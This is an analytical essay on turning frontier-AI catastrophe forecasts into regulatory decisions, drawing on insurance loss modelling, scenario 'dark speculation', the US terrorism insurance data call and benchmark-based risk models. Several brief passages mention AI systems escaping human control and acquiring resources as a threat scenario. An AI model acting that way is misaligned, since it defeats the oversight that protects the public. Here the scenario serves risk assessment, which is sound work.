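# From risk estimates to decisions: how institutions should judge catastrophic risk from frontier AI

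## What decision-makers are given and what they must decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models and the governments that oversee them have to decide what to do about catastrophes the models might cause or help someone cause, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen, a collapse of the power grid or, at the extreme, human extinction. None of these has happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past cases. People estimate it instead, and their estimates differ.

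An official who must decide whether a developer may release a new model can say yes, no or wait. By late 2026, this official could consult many published risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting events. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the same institute, gives the median answer of four leading AI models to similar questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's answers and revise their own. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives a personal estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, and the Forecasting Research Institute quotes another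 from Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic.

| Who estimated | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities lead to over 1 million deaths, over $100bn in losses or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030; by 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
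| AI models, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By 2030; by 2050 | 0.47%; 6% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Amodei, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | About 50% |

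Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so the 0.3% and the 21.5% for 2030 describe very different events. Estimates also depend on the assumed pace of AI progress. The surveyed experts put the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and at 1% if it is rapid. But some disagreement remains even when the question is the same. The four AI models' estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published an exercise with 22 people who already disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after they worked through the disagreement together.

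### Frequency, severity and expected annual loss

Insurers split a risk into frequency, the expected number of events of a given kind per year, and severity, the size of the loss if the event happens. Suppose some kind of AI-assisted attack has a frequency of 1 in 100 per year and would cost $100bn. Its expected annual loss, meaning the average loss per year, is 0.01 × $100bn = $1bn. If a lesser event, say a long failure of a cloud provider, happens once in ten years on average and costs $2bn, it adds $0.2bn, and the total comes to $1.2bn. In general, with frequencies λ and average severities ξ:

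expected annual loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes, starting from a simple insurance model called the compound Poisson process. In this model, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, each event causes a loss of random size, and the total loss over a period is the sum of these losses.

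In the attack example, the expected annual loss is $1bn, but the actual loss is zero in about 99 years out of 100 and $100bn in the other. An insurer that could pay $1bn every year without trouble might not survive a single $100bn loss. The expected annual loss is only the average of the loss distribution, which is the full set of possible annual losses and their probabilities.

The official's file lacks some of what this scheme requires. Its probabilities cover periods of several years, so they need converting to yearly frequencies. If the risk stays constant, 2% by the end of 2050 is about 0.08% a year, and 21.5% over five years is nearly 5% a year. The larger gap is severity. An event that counts towards the 62% might kill 50 people or 50 million, because the survey question sets only a minimum. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* comes closer to what an insurer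 would want. Its median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With a death toll of 100,000, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500.

The forecasters give frequencies without severities, and figures from the insurance industry can have the opposite gap. Each year the US Treasury gives insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, with losses above $240bn. But the Treasury asks mainly about the loss and hardly at all about how likely the attack is.

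### Three states of knowledge

The sum above also requires a complete list of events and a number for the frequency of each. Sometimes both are available. A casino knows the odds at its roulette tables, and a motor insurer with decades of claims comes close. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how it harms the patient, so the open question is how often a given dose causes it, which trials can measure.

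The economist Frank Knight described a harder case in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In 2020, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King used the term "radical uncertainty" for a still harder case, in which nobody can even list all the events that matter.

Each of these states applies to some AI risks. The FBI counted $10.3bn in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21bn in 2025, so an analyst can at least extrapolate the trend. A terrorist attack on a subway using a nerve agent made with a model's help, one of the scenarios Carpenter and colleagues describe, falls under Knightian uncertainty because people can imagine it but have no frequency for it. Radical uncertainty covers whatever no one has yet described.

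This unwritten part is probably large for frontier AI. The models are general-purpose, so users keep finding applications that the developer did not foresee, and a very capable model could find routes to a goal that no human tester thought of. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's internal structure comes from an optimisation process, whereas engineers design an aircraft part by part, and that observing a model in the laboratory gives little certainty about how it will behave elsewhere. However, AI differs from medicine partly because it is newer. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make the harms of drugs countable. Some AI risks that are radically uncertain today may likewise become possible to estimate with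 ordinary statistics.

An event missing from the list adds zero to the expected annual loss, whatever its true size. Carpenter and colleagues therefore sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those known only to God. They call the estimated loss from the observed and imagined ones the process-knowable risk estimate (PKRE). A PKRE is not necessarily a minimum, because the estimates for the imagined events might be too high.

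Broad survey questions don't need a list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050" covers every route to that outcome, including routes nobody has thought of. This is an advantage, but the answer doesn't show which safeguard would help, and forecasters must allow for the unimagined routes with no way to check whether their allowance is right.

### Who supplies the estimates and who decides

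Scenario writers describe how a catastrophe would unfold, in enough detail for someone to estimate its losses. They include military-style war-gamers and the Treasury officials behind the yearly terrorism exercise. Underwriters, who usually work for insurers, estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Forecasters and subject experts supply most of the probabilities now in circulation, and AI models have begun to supply some. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios and estimates are of little use apart, because estimates made without scenarios leave out parts of the risk, and no one can weigh one risk against another using scenarios alone. Carpenter and colleagues want to pair scenario writers with underwriters for much the same reason.

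Developers also have many test results, which people easily mistake for risk estimates. A test may show that a model can help design a toxin, but how often people would use it that way and how large the losses would be depend on the attackers, their targets and the defences in place. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues treat test scores as inputs to a risk model rather than as its output.

A developer's board decides whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. Regulators can permit the release, restrict it or attach conditions. Legislatures decide what powers regulators have and who pays after a disaster, and insurers decide what to cover and at what price. Institutions already face these decisions. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in leading banks to discuss the threats from Anthropic's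 model Claude Mythos. On 12 June the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### From an estimate to a judgment

Risk-management standards separate risk analysis from risk evaluation, which people conflate in everyday speech. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk analysis as determining how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk evaluation as comparing the result with criteria fixed beforehand to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The official's file contains a risk analysis but no risk evaluation.

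It is also analysis of the wrong thing, or at least of something much bigger than the decision. The headline figures describe the risk from AI in the whole world, and the official controls one release. What matters for a yes or a no is how much the risk changes with the answer. Saeri and colleagues come nearest to this. Their 21.5% assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are, and it falls to 12% if they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. The drop is more useful to a regulator than either figure, although it assumes that everybody acts at once, and each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be. (The decimal point in 21.5% is an instance of false precision, stating an estimate more exactly than the evidence allows.)

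The official also needs to know the alternatives to full release or refusal, which include gradual release, access for a few vetted customers, and access only through the developer's own servers. Each has its own risk and cost. If a safeguard halved the frequency of the $100bn attack, it would save $0.5bn a year on average. It would be worth buying at $0.3bn a year, but at $0.8bn only if the decision-maker were willing to pay extra to make a $100bn loss less likely. How much extra to pay is a question of values, which better estimates cannot settle. So is how to weigh deaths against money, or the interests of people who gain from a model against those of people it endangers. Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers and democratic debate.

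It is easy to slip from estimating a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". But their paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and its percentages as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies. A regulator may still decide that 10% is too high, but it would have to defend that threshold as its own choice.

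A judgment about risk needs someone accountable for it, because no one has to answer for the median of a survey. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and companies have to meet it. Ziosi and colleagues describe frontier AI developers as mostly applying their own thresholds, which differ between firms and often include no safety margin.

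### Doing too little and doing too much

A decision-maker can do too little, by allowing an activity or leaving out a safeguard when the true risk was high enough to justify stepping in, or too much, by forbidding, delaying or burdening an activity when the true risk did not justify it. In both cases the standard is what the same decision-maker, with the same values, would have done had it known the risk. The outcome is a poor guide to which error, if any, it made. A regulator that accepts the 1-in-100 yearly risk of an attack has about a 90% chance of seeing no attack in a decade, which will seem to confirm its decision even if the decision was wrong.

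The harm from doing too little falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks, but at most moderately responsible for preventing them. They assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A disaster could also hurt developers, through lawsuits and damaged reputations, but a firm that delays for safety bears all the losses from the delay and gets only part of the benefit.

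Restricting a model too much costs the developer revenue, a visible loss that gives it reason to complain. It also harms people who would have used the model, many of whom will never know. For example, a patient whose drug arrives two years late cannot trace the delay to a licensing decision. If the directive of June 2026 went too far, it harmed Anthropic and foreign users, who have no vote in the United States.

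People disagree sharply about whether overregulating or underregulating AI is the worse error. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation, and thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Carpenter and colleagues model the opposite danger, in which one badly inflated estimate could push the total over a red-line threshold, the level of estimated risk at which a regulator stops or delays the technology.

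A low estimate helps the relaxed side of this dispute less than one might expect, because even a 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths by 2030 amounts to 2.4 million expected deaths. But that figure covers all AI worldwide, and a restriction on one model should be credited only with the part of the risk it removes. That part could be close to zero if users switch to a comparable model. Grace's argument therefore supports a general halt much more strongly than any single refusal.

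Waiting can lead to either error, since it delays the benefits and leaves any existing risk in place. It makes sense when useful information is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a case where such information came from a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work in biology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The range of their estimates also narrowed noticeably, probably in part because they had by then seen each other's forecasts. The trial dates from mid-2025, and an official judging a newer model can rely on it only as far as that model resembles the ones tested.

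## Commissioning scenarios, probabilities and losses

An institution that wants figures for a catastrophe that has never happened has to commission them. There are two developed proposals for frontier AI. Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing scenario writers with underwriters. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, starts from tests of AI models and estimates how a model's abilities would change the odds at each step of an attack.

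### How a round of dark speculation works

Carpenter and colleagues call their procedure "dark speculation". It needs an agency to write the scenarios, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, and a community of underwriters to assess them. A round goes like this:

1. The agency writes one scenario in which AI contributes to a large loss.
2. It sends the text to the underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
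3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch what happens in the real world and update their estimates for catastrophes that have already occurred.
4. The agency updates the PKRE, the sum of the estimates for observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the scenario along with the revised frequencies and severities.
6. It writes another scenario, and the steps repeat.

Each round moves one catastrophe from the unimagined class to the imagined class. An imagined catastrophe that later happens joins the observed class. In the model, people record and remember every scenario, so nothing moves back. Without speculation, people would still learn about the unimagined catastrophes eventually, as each one happened, so the purpose of speculating is to learn about them sooner.

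The procedure helps counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur. But it can also create false confidence, and the PKRE gives no warning of this. An agency with fifty finished scenarios may come to believe that it has thought of nearly everything, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that an analyst who speculates could therefore underestimate what remains unimagined.

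The scenarios have to be specific. The model for them is a scenario the US Treasury sent to insurers, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It gives the street corner, the hour and the wind direction, so an insurer can look up which of its policies lie in the contaminated area. Carpenter and colleagues formally define a scenario as a chain of events, each with its actors (people, machines or nature), their actions and the circumstances.

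They also want at least one link in the chain where a different action, by a person or a machine, would have prevented the catastrophe. In their example, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's help. If someone had been monitoring requests to the model, a suspicious request would have led the security services to check laboratories and perhaps warn the transit system. Underwriters can then price the scenario with and without the precaution, and the difference shows what the precaution is worth. Including such a point may also make the estimate more realistic. People try to stop attacks, and an underwriter who reads a scenario in which nobody tries may set the frequency too high.

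### The arithmetic of an imagined loss

For one kind of event, the mean annual loss is λξ, the frequency times the average severity. To find how widely the annual loss varies around that mean, let σ be the standard deviation of the severity, a measure of how much the loss differs from one such event to another. Then, for a single year:

variance of the loss = λ(σ² + ξ²)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation of the annual loss. It includes ξ² because the annual loss would vary even if every event cost exactly the same, as most years have no event and a few have one. (An equation in the body of the paper has ξ in place of ξ². The appendix has the correct form. The other version would add dollars to squared dollars.)

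In the earlier example of an AI-assisted attack, the frequency is 0.01 per year and the average severity is $100bn, so the mean annual loss is $1bn. If the severity has a standard deviation of $150bn, the variance of the annual loss is 0.01 × (150² + 100²) = 325 in squared billions of dollars. The standard deviation of the annual loss is therefore about $18bn, eighteen times the mean. It would be $10bn if every attack cost exactly $100bn.

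An analyst who commissions no scenarios still reads the news and will have thought of some of the danger, so in the model the analyst notices a share π of the imagined risk. With π = 0.3, the analyst reports a mean annual loss of $0.3bn, which is $0.7bn below the figure from speculation. The standard deviation falls from $18bn to about $9.9bn. In the model, the analyst underestimates how often catastrophes happen but keeps the same estimate of how bad each one would be. In general, the shortfall in the mean is (1 − π)λξ for each kind of event, summed over all the kinds on which the agency has speculated.

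The shortfall can shrink over time, falling to $0.4bn if the analyst gradually becomes aware of 60% of the imagined risk. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that speculation is most valuable in its early rounds, though they suspect that people outside such a programme would notice little.

They also allow for errors by the underwriters, who never observe the loss they are estimating. If these errors average zero, they increase the variance and leave the mean unchanged. In the example, an error with a standard deviation of $100bn would raise the standard deviation of the annual loss from about $18bn to about $21bn.

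### When to stop commissioning

Each round costs money, both for the scenario and for the underwriters' work. Carpenter and colleagues would have the agency commission another round as long as

cost of scenario + cost of underwriting ≤ ΔL + ΔM + ΔO

where Δ means the change that one more round brings about. L is the value of better statistics, M is the value of the precautions that scenarios suggest, and O is an "option value", which they leave general. To work out L, the decision-maker has to set a penalty for each unit of error in the mean and another for each unit of error in the variance.

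Suppose a round costs $2m and the agency values each $1bn correction to the mean annual loss at $10m. If the last three rounds moved the mean by $0.5bn, $0.3bn and $0.1bn, those corrections were worth $5m, $3m and $1m. An agency that expects the next round to resemble the last should stop, unless it also expects to find precautions worth at least $1m.

In a second version of the rule, longer scenarios cost more. Here the extra detail improves only the estimate of the variance of losses, so the statistical case for paying for it depends on how much the decision-maker cares about that variance as well as the average loss. Carpenter and colleagues prove that a best stopping point exists, but the agency may never reach it. If new AI capabilities keep creating new kinds of risk, the agency might have good reason to keep commissioning scenarios forever. An agency can also restart after stopping,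 although by then it may have lost staff and their expertise.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires forecasting the value of a scenario nobody has thought of yet. Past rounds offer some guidance within a familiar category, such as attacks on cloud providers, but much less for a new category. The rule also rewards exaggeration. Since L depends on how far a round moves the estimate, a scenario with a wildly exaggerated loss looks especially valuable. An agency that applied the rule mechanically could end up giving most of its work to its most alarming writers.

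### Biased compared with what?

When an analyst doesn't speculate, Carpenter and colleagues call the resulting shortfall a "bias". Bias normally means a tendency to miss the truth in a particular direction, but they measure this shortfall against the PKRE, which is itself an estimate.

If the true frequency of the attack in the example is 1 in 1,000 per year, the true mean annual loss is $0.1bn. The agency's figure of $1bn is then $0.9bn too high, while the analyst who ignored 70% of the imagined risk reports $0.3bn, which is only $0.2bn too high. The proofs still hold, because they show only that leaving positive terms out of a sum makes it smaller, not that the larger sum is more accurate. The paper assumes that the other analyst cannot have a better estimate of the imagined risk than the speculator.

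The treatment of underwriters' errors doesn't fill this gap, because it deals with errors that average out to zero, and those are harmless. The worry about imagined catastrophes is that everyone's estimates might be biased in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues do consider one inflated estimate that pushes the total over a red-line threshold, but as a separate case. They also write that even biased speculation is better than none so long as it produces new scenarios. Such speculation does increase the number of catastrophes people have considered, but whether it makes the total more accurate depends on how large the bias is.

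It is still not sensible to enter zero for a catastrophe that people have imagined and consider possible. But the case for the PKRE depends on whether underwriters can estimate such events tolerably well, which is an empirical question. Carpenter and colleagues seem to agree, since they say the best way to refute their idea would be to try it.

The total could also be too high because scenarios overlap. Suppose one scenario is a nerve-agent attack on a subway and another is a chemical attack on public transport. If the underwriters' frequency for the second already includes subways, the sum counts subway attacks twice. The formulas average the rounds within each category of risk and then add up the categories. Two scenarios that each have a mean annual loss of $1bn therefore contribute $1bn in total if the agency puts them in the same category and $2bn if it puts them in different ones. Someone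 has to define the categories before the underwriting starts, and the published PKRE should include the definitions.

The detail that makes scenarios useful also makes their frequency hard to estimate. The chance of a car bomb at one named corner in Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero. An underwriter can sensibly estimate only the frequency of attacks broadly like it, which might mean any radioactive bomb in any American city, or only in the larger ones. Severity, however, is easier to estimate when the scenario is narrow. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details of a scenario are enough for estimating either. The agency could address this by sending out two texts, the scenario itself for estimating the loss and a definition of the class it represents for estimating the frequency.

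### The Treasury's terrorism data call

Half of the procedure already exists. Before September 2001, American insurers generally didn't exclude terrorism from their commercial policies. They began to do so after the attacks of 11 September cost them about $59bn in 2024 dollars. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and the government to share extreme losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the terms. Once the industry's losses from officially certified attacks pass $200m in a year, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. Total cover stops at $100bn a year, and the government can recover what it spent through a surcharge on later policies.

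The Treasury monitors how the programme is working through a yearly data call, in which insurers report specified figures. The first, in 2016, was voluntary, but participation has been mandatory since 2017. Most of the questions cover routine matters such as premiums and the location of insured property. In every mandatory data call, the Treasury has also described a hypothetical attack and asked insurers how much they would have to pay.

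The smallest firms, with under $10m in relevant premiums, don't have to report. Other insurers with less than $1bn in both premiums and financial reserves count as small and get a form without the questions about the hypothetical attack, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). The insurers that do have to answer those questions held 89% of the premiums reported in 2026. The response rate that year, measured by premiums, was at least 99.7% among the larger domestic insurers and at least 74.1% among small ones. By comparison, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) count 57 underwriting firms in the 2023 disaster exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and cite an estimate of more than 700 insurers in the Treasury's 2017 data call.

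In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud provider with malware, and service takes up to a week to return. The answers add up to about $14.6bn in insured losses. Damage to buildings and injuries to workers account for about $1.6bn of this, and nearly all the rest comes from cyber policies. Treasury would pay about $4.8bn of the total and later recover all of that payment. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, produced about $1.5bn in insured losses.

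Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that would cause losses above $240bn, more than sixteen times the Ashburn loss and more than twice the programme's annual cap.

The same paper puts federal spending on the programme at only $4m to $7m a year, not counting the time insurers spend on their answers.

The data call shows that a government can get almost a whole industry to estimate losses from an invented attack, year after year, but not that the estimates are right. No certified act of terrorism has ever triggered the programme, as Hemenway (2026) notes in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, so the Treasury has never been able to compare an estimate with actual losses from a certified attack.

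The data call shows even less about probabilities, because it doesn't collect them. The Federal Insurance Office gets frequencies from elsewhere. It ran a cyber-risk modelling tool 10,000 times on a ransomware attack that spreads through a widely used operating system. For a portfolio representing 61 insurers, the tool gave an average annual loss of $239m, with a 1-in-100 chance in any year of losing at least $3.3bn and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing at least $49bn. Such a tool can draw on past ransomware worms, but there is no comparable record for most AI catastrophes. The data call therefore offers no precedent for the step on which the PKRE depends, in which underwriters assign a frequency to an unprecedented event.

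The loss figures also cover only what insurers would pay, which is a small part of some kinds of damage. White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57bn and $109bn in 2016. American cyber insurance claims came to only about $3bn in 2023, according to *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment sent to the Treasury by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Except in 2020, the Treasury has also not asked about liability policies, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. Liability claims made up an estimated 12% of the losses from 11 September. The share could easily be higher after an AI catastrophe, because the developer and its business customers would be obvious targets for lawsuits.

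### A data call for AI

In August 2026 Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit called on the US government to set up a similar exercise for AI, called "TRIP for AI" after the initials of the terrorism programme. They argue that the scenarios would be useful even if the loss estimates were noisy, because writing down how a disaster unfolds helps people notice ways to prevent it. War-gamers already produce such scenarios. RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises in which people lose control of an AI model. These exercises lack a systematic estimate of the losses, which insurers have the actuaries, computing power and habits to provide. Repeating TRIP for AI each year would also let officials and insurers get better at it.

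They offer the history of terrorism insurance as encouragement, since it seemed a lost cause in the autumn of 2001 and is now a thriving market. But the data call probably explains little of that recovery. It started fourteen years after Congress had required insurers to offer cover and promised to share their losses, and the insurers and businesses that the Federal Insurance Office consulted attribute the availability of cover to the programme as a whole. An AI data call could still be worthwhile, even if AI risk proves uninsurable.

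Some of the supporting infrastructure is also less advanced than the essay suggests. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit describe a partnership between the Treasury and the National Science Foundation to set up a research centre on modelling terrorism and cyber risks. In June 2026 the partnership consisted of planning grants for two proposed centres.

They address two objections themselves. One is that the Treasury asks about a few buildings in Virginia, while an AI catastrophe might be global. They reply that an AI-assisted bioweapon or cyberattack would do the kinds of damage insurers already study in cases without AI. They add that nobody can know whether the method works until someone tests it, and that any policy for frontier AI will have to operate on a large scale.

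The first of these replies is good for severity, because an epidemic kills people in the same way whoever designed the pathogen. It is much weaker for frequency, since the main fear about AI is that it would make such attacks more common or make them possible for people who couldn't carry them out before. It also doesn't help with a catastrophe that has no counterpart without AI, such as a model that escapes human control and acquires resources of its own. Insurers have no special knowledge of such events, so their estimates might be no better than anyone else's.

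The other objection is that one disaster might set off others. FDD says this is already a problem in cyber insurance. Three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies have most of the market for large-scale cloud infrastructure, so a single flaw can lead a large share of an insurer's customers to claim at once. Reinsurers have the same problem. FDD adds that the terrorism programme was designed to restore a kind of cover that had disappeared, and recommends a separate federal programme for cyber losses.

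Connections between disasters affect the mean loss less than the rest of the loss distribution. For example, two kinds of attack that each happen about once in 100 years and cause $100bn in losses each time have a combined mean annual loss of $2bn, whether or not they are connected. If they are independent, both happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if half of the attacks of one kind trigger an attack of the other kind, and the overall frequencies stay the same, both happen in the same year about once in 200 years. An insurer or government that assumed independence would underestimate the chance of a $200bn loss in one year by a factor of fifty.

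Carpenter and colleagues' formal model assumes that events arrive independently. They acknowledge that real attacks may cluster, for example after someone discovers a new exploit, and say the model could be adapted. A data call could address some of this clustering more directly by describing a scenario in which one event sets off others. The Ashburn scenario does this in a small way by combining an attack on buildings with an attack on the cloud. But each event added to a chain multiplies the number of possible chains, and an agency that publishes one scenario a year can cover very few of them.

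The federal terrorism insurance programme that would serve as the model is likely to continue beyond its planned expiry at the end of 2027. The Senate voted by unanimous consent on 28 September 2026 to extend it until 2034. The House passed the measure on 8 December, and it then went to President Trump for signature (Hemenway 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

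The Treasury might not need a new law for a first trial. The existing law lets it collect information on any matter the Treasury secretary considers appropriate for judging the programme, and the Treasury already chooses a new scenario every year. It could presumably choose a terrorist attack carried out with the help of an AI model. An accident, or an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, would be harder to include, because the law defines terrorism as an act by individuals trying to coerce the public or the government. A trial on terrorism would still be informative if the Treasury added one question to the form, asking insurers how likely they think the attack is. The spread of their answers would give a first indication of whether underwriters share any basis for such estimates.

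### From test scores to losses

Dark speculation produces an estimate for a kind of catastrophe. It doesn't say how much of the risk comes from a particular model. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) addresses this question in six steps:

1. Define a scenario.
2. Break it down into quantities that people can estimate, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success.
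3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which the attackers have no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine everything into an estimate of the total risk.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that criminal groups attack companies in a certain way and that experts have settled on these values:

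| Quantity | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Average loss per success | $2m | $2m |
| Expected annual loss | $20m | $48m |

The expected annual loss is the product of the four rows above it. The model adds $28m to this loss, and a regulator can see where the increase comes from. If a safeguard brought the chance of success back down to 5%, the expected loss with the model would fall to $30m a year, which would remove most of the added risk.

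Experts give a range for each quantity, because a single value would hide how unsure they are. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws one value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a distribution of losses, which gives estimates such as "there is a 5% chance that losses exceed $200m a year".

SaferAI applied the method to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine risk models for different kinds of attack. Each one divides an attack into stages taken from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The indicators are scores on Cybench, a benchmark of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench,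 a benchmark of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

Human experts translated the scores into changes in these quantities through a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds like the one by Saeri and colleagues. The researchers also used simulated experts, language models instructed to make estimates as a specialist would. The results suggest that AI increases risk overall by making attacks faster and more effective and allowing them to reach more targets. The reasons for the increase differ between the nine risk models, so a safeguard that works well against one kind of attack may do little against another.

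The fifth step is the weakest because it relies on expert opinion to link benchmark scores, which are measured, to the frequency of ordinary cyberattacks, which is at least partly on record. Nobody has observed how much more often criminals succeed when their model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks instead of 40%. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the score and the estimated risk also stop rising, even if the models keep improving. Anyone who uses the method on a late-2026 model therefore needs tests that this model still fails.

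When experts err in the same direction, multiplying their estimates compounds the error. If each of the four quantities in the example were 50% too high, the expected annual loss would be about five times the correct figure. Simulated experts make it easy to collect more estimates, but they may all overlook the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Still, outsiders can check this kind of estimate more easily than a single frequency from an underwriter. They can dispute one row of the table without rejecting the others, and evidence on some rows will be available fairly soon. For example, if the number of groups attempting the attack hasn't risen a year after the model's release, the experts were probably wrong about that number.

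SaferAI intends the method for other large-scale risks too, including loss of control over AI, but the third step, estimating the risk without AI, works less well for these. Cybercrime existed long before language models, so experts can estimate that risk from past records. The record for engineered epidemics is much thinner. For an AI system that escapes human control, the risk without AI is zero by definition, so the whole estimate has to come from the step that rests on opinion.

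## Combining estimates that disagree

Underwriters who read the same scenario will give different frequencies, and experts who see the same benchmark score will disagree about how much the model helps attackers. An institution that wants one figure has to decide whether to combine the estimates, whose to include, how much weight to give each and which kind of average to take. These choices can make the result several times higher or lower.

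### Whether to combine

In the spring of 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of their answers. The head of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the chance at 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior intelligence official, put it at 60%. Most estimates were near 80%, but some were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about even.

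Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama should have received a single number. They imagine two identical-looking urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one, and should bet as if a single urn held 60% red marbles. Likewise, anyone who finds several probabilities equally credible should act on their average. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's figure.

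Friedman and Zeckhauser would then adjust for credibility. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" told to be sceptical, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. But Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the team leader's 95% may have been meant to push the president into acting, and leaving out both estimates gives an average of 70%. Most of those present were also near 80%, so the four figures don't represent one person each. Credibility is a matter of judgment, but the advice works fairly well here, because an adviser could only get down to 50% by giving most of the weight to the lowest estimates. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that doesn't show who was right, because it is unsurprising whether the chance was 50% or 69%.

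A decision-maker can't judge from an average alone whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to also report how far the estimate could move within a set time. In one of their examples, the chance is 70% today, and there is an even chance that another month of work will settle the matter. In another it is also 70%, but the analysts have exhausted their sources and expect their estimate to be between 60% and 80% at the end of the month. A president has much more reason to wait in the first case.

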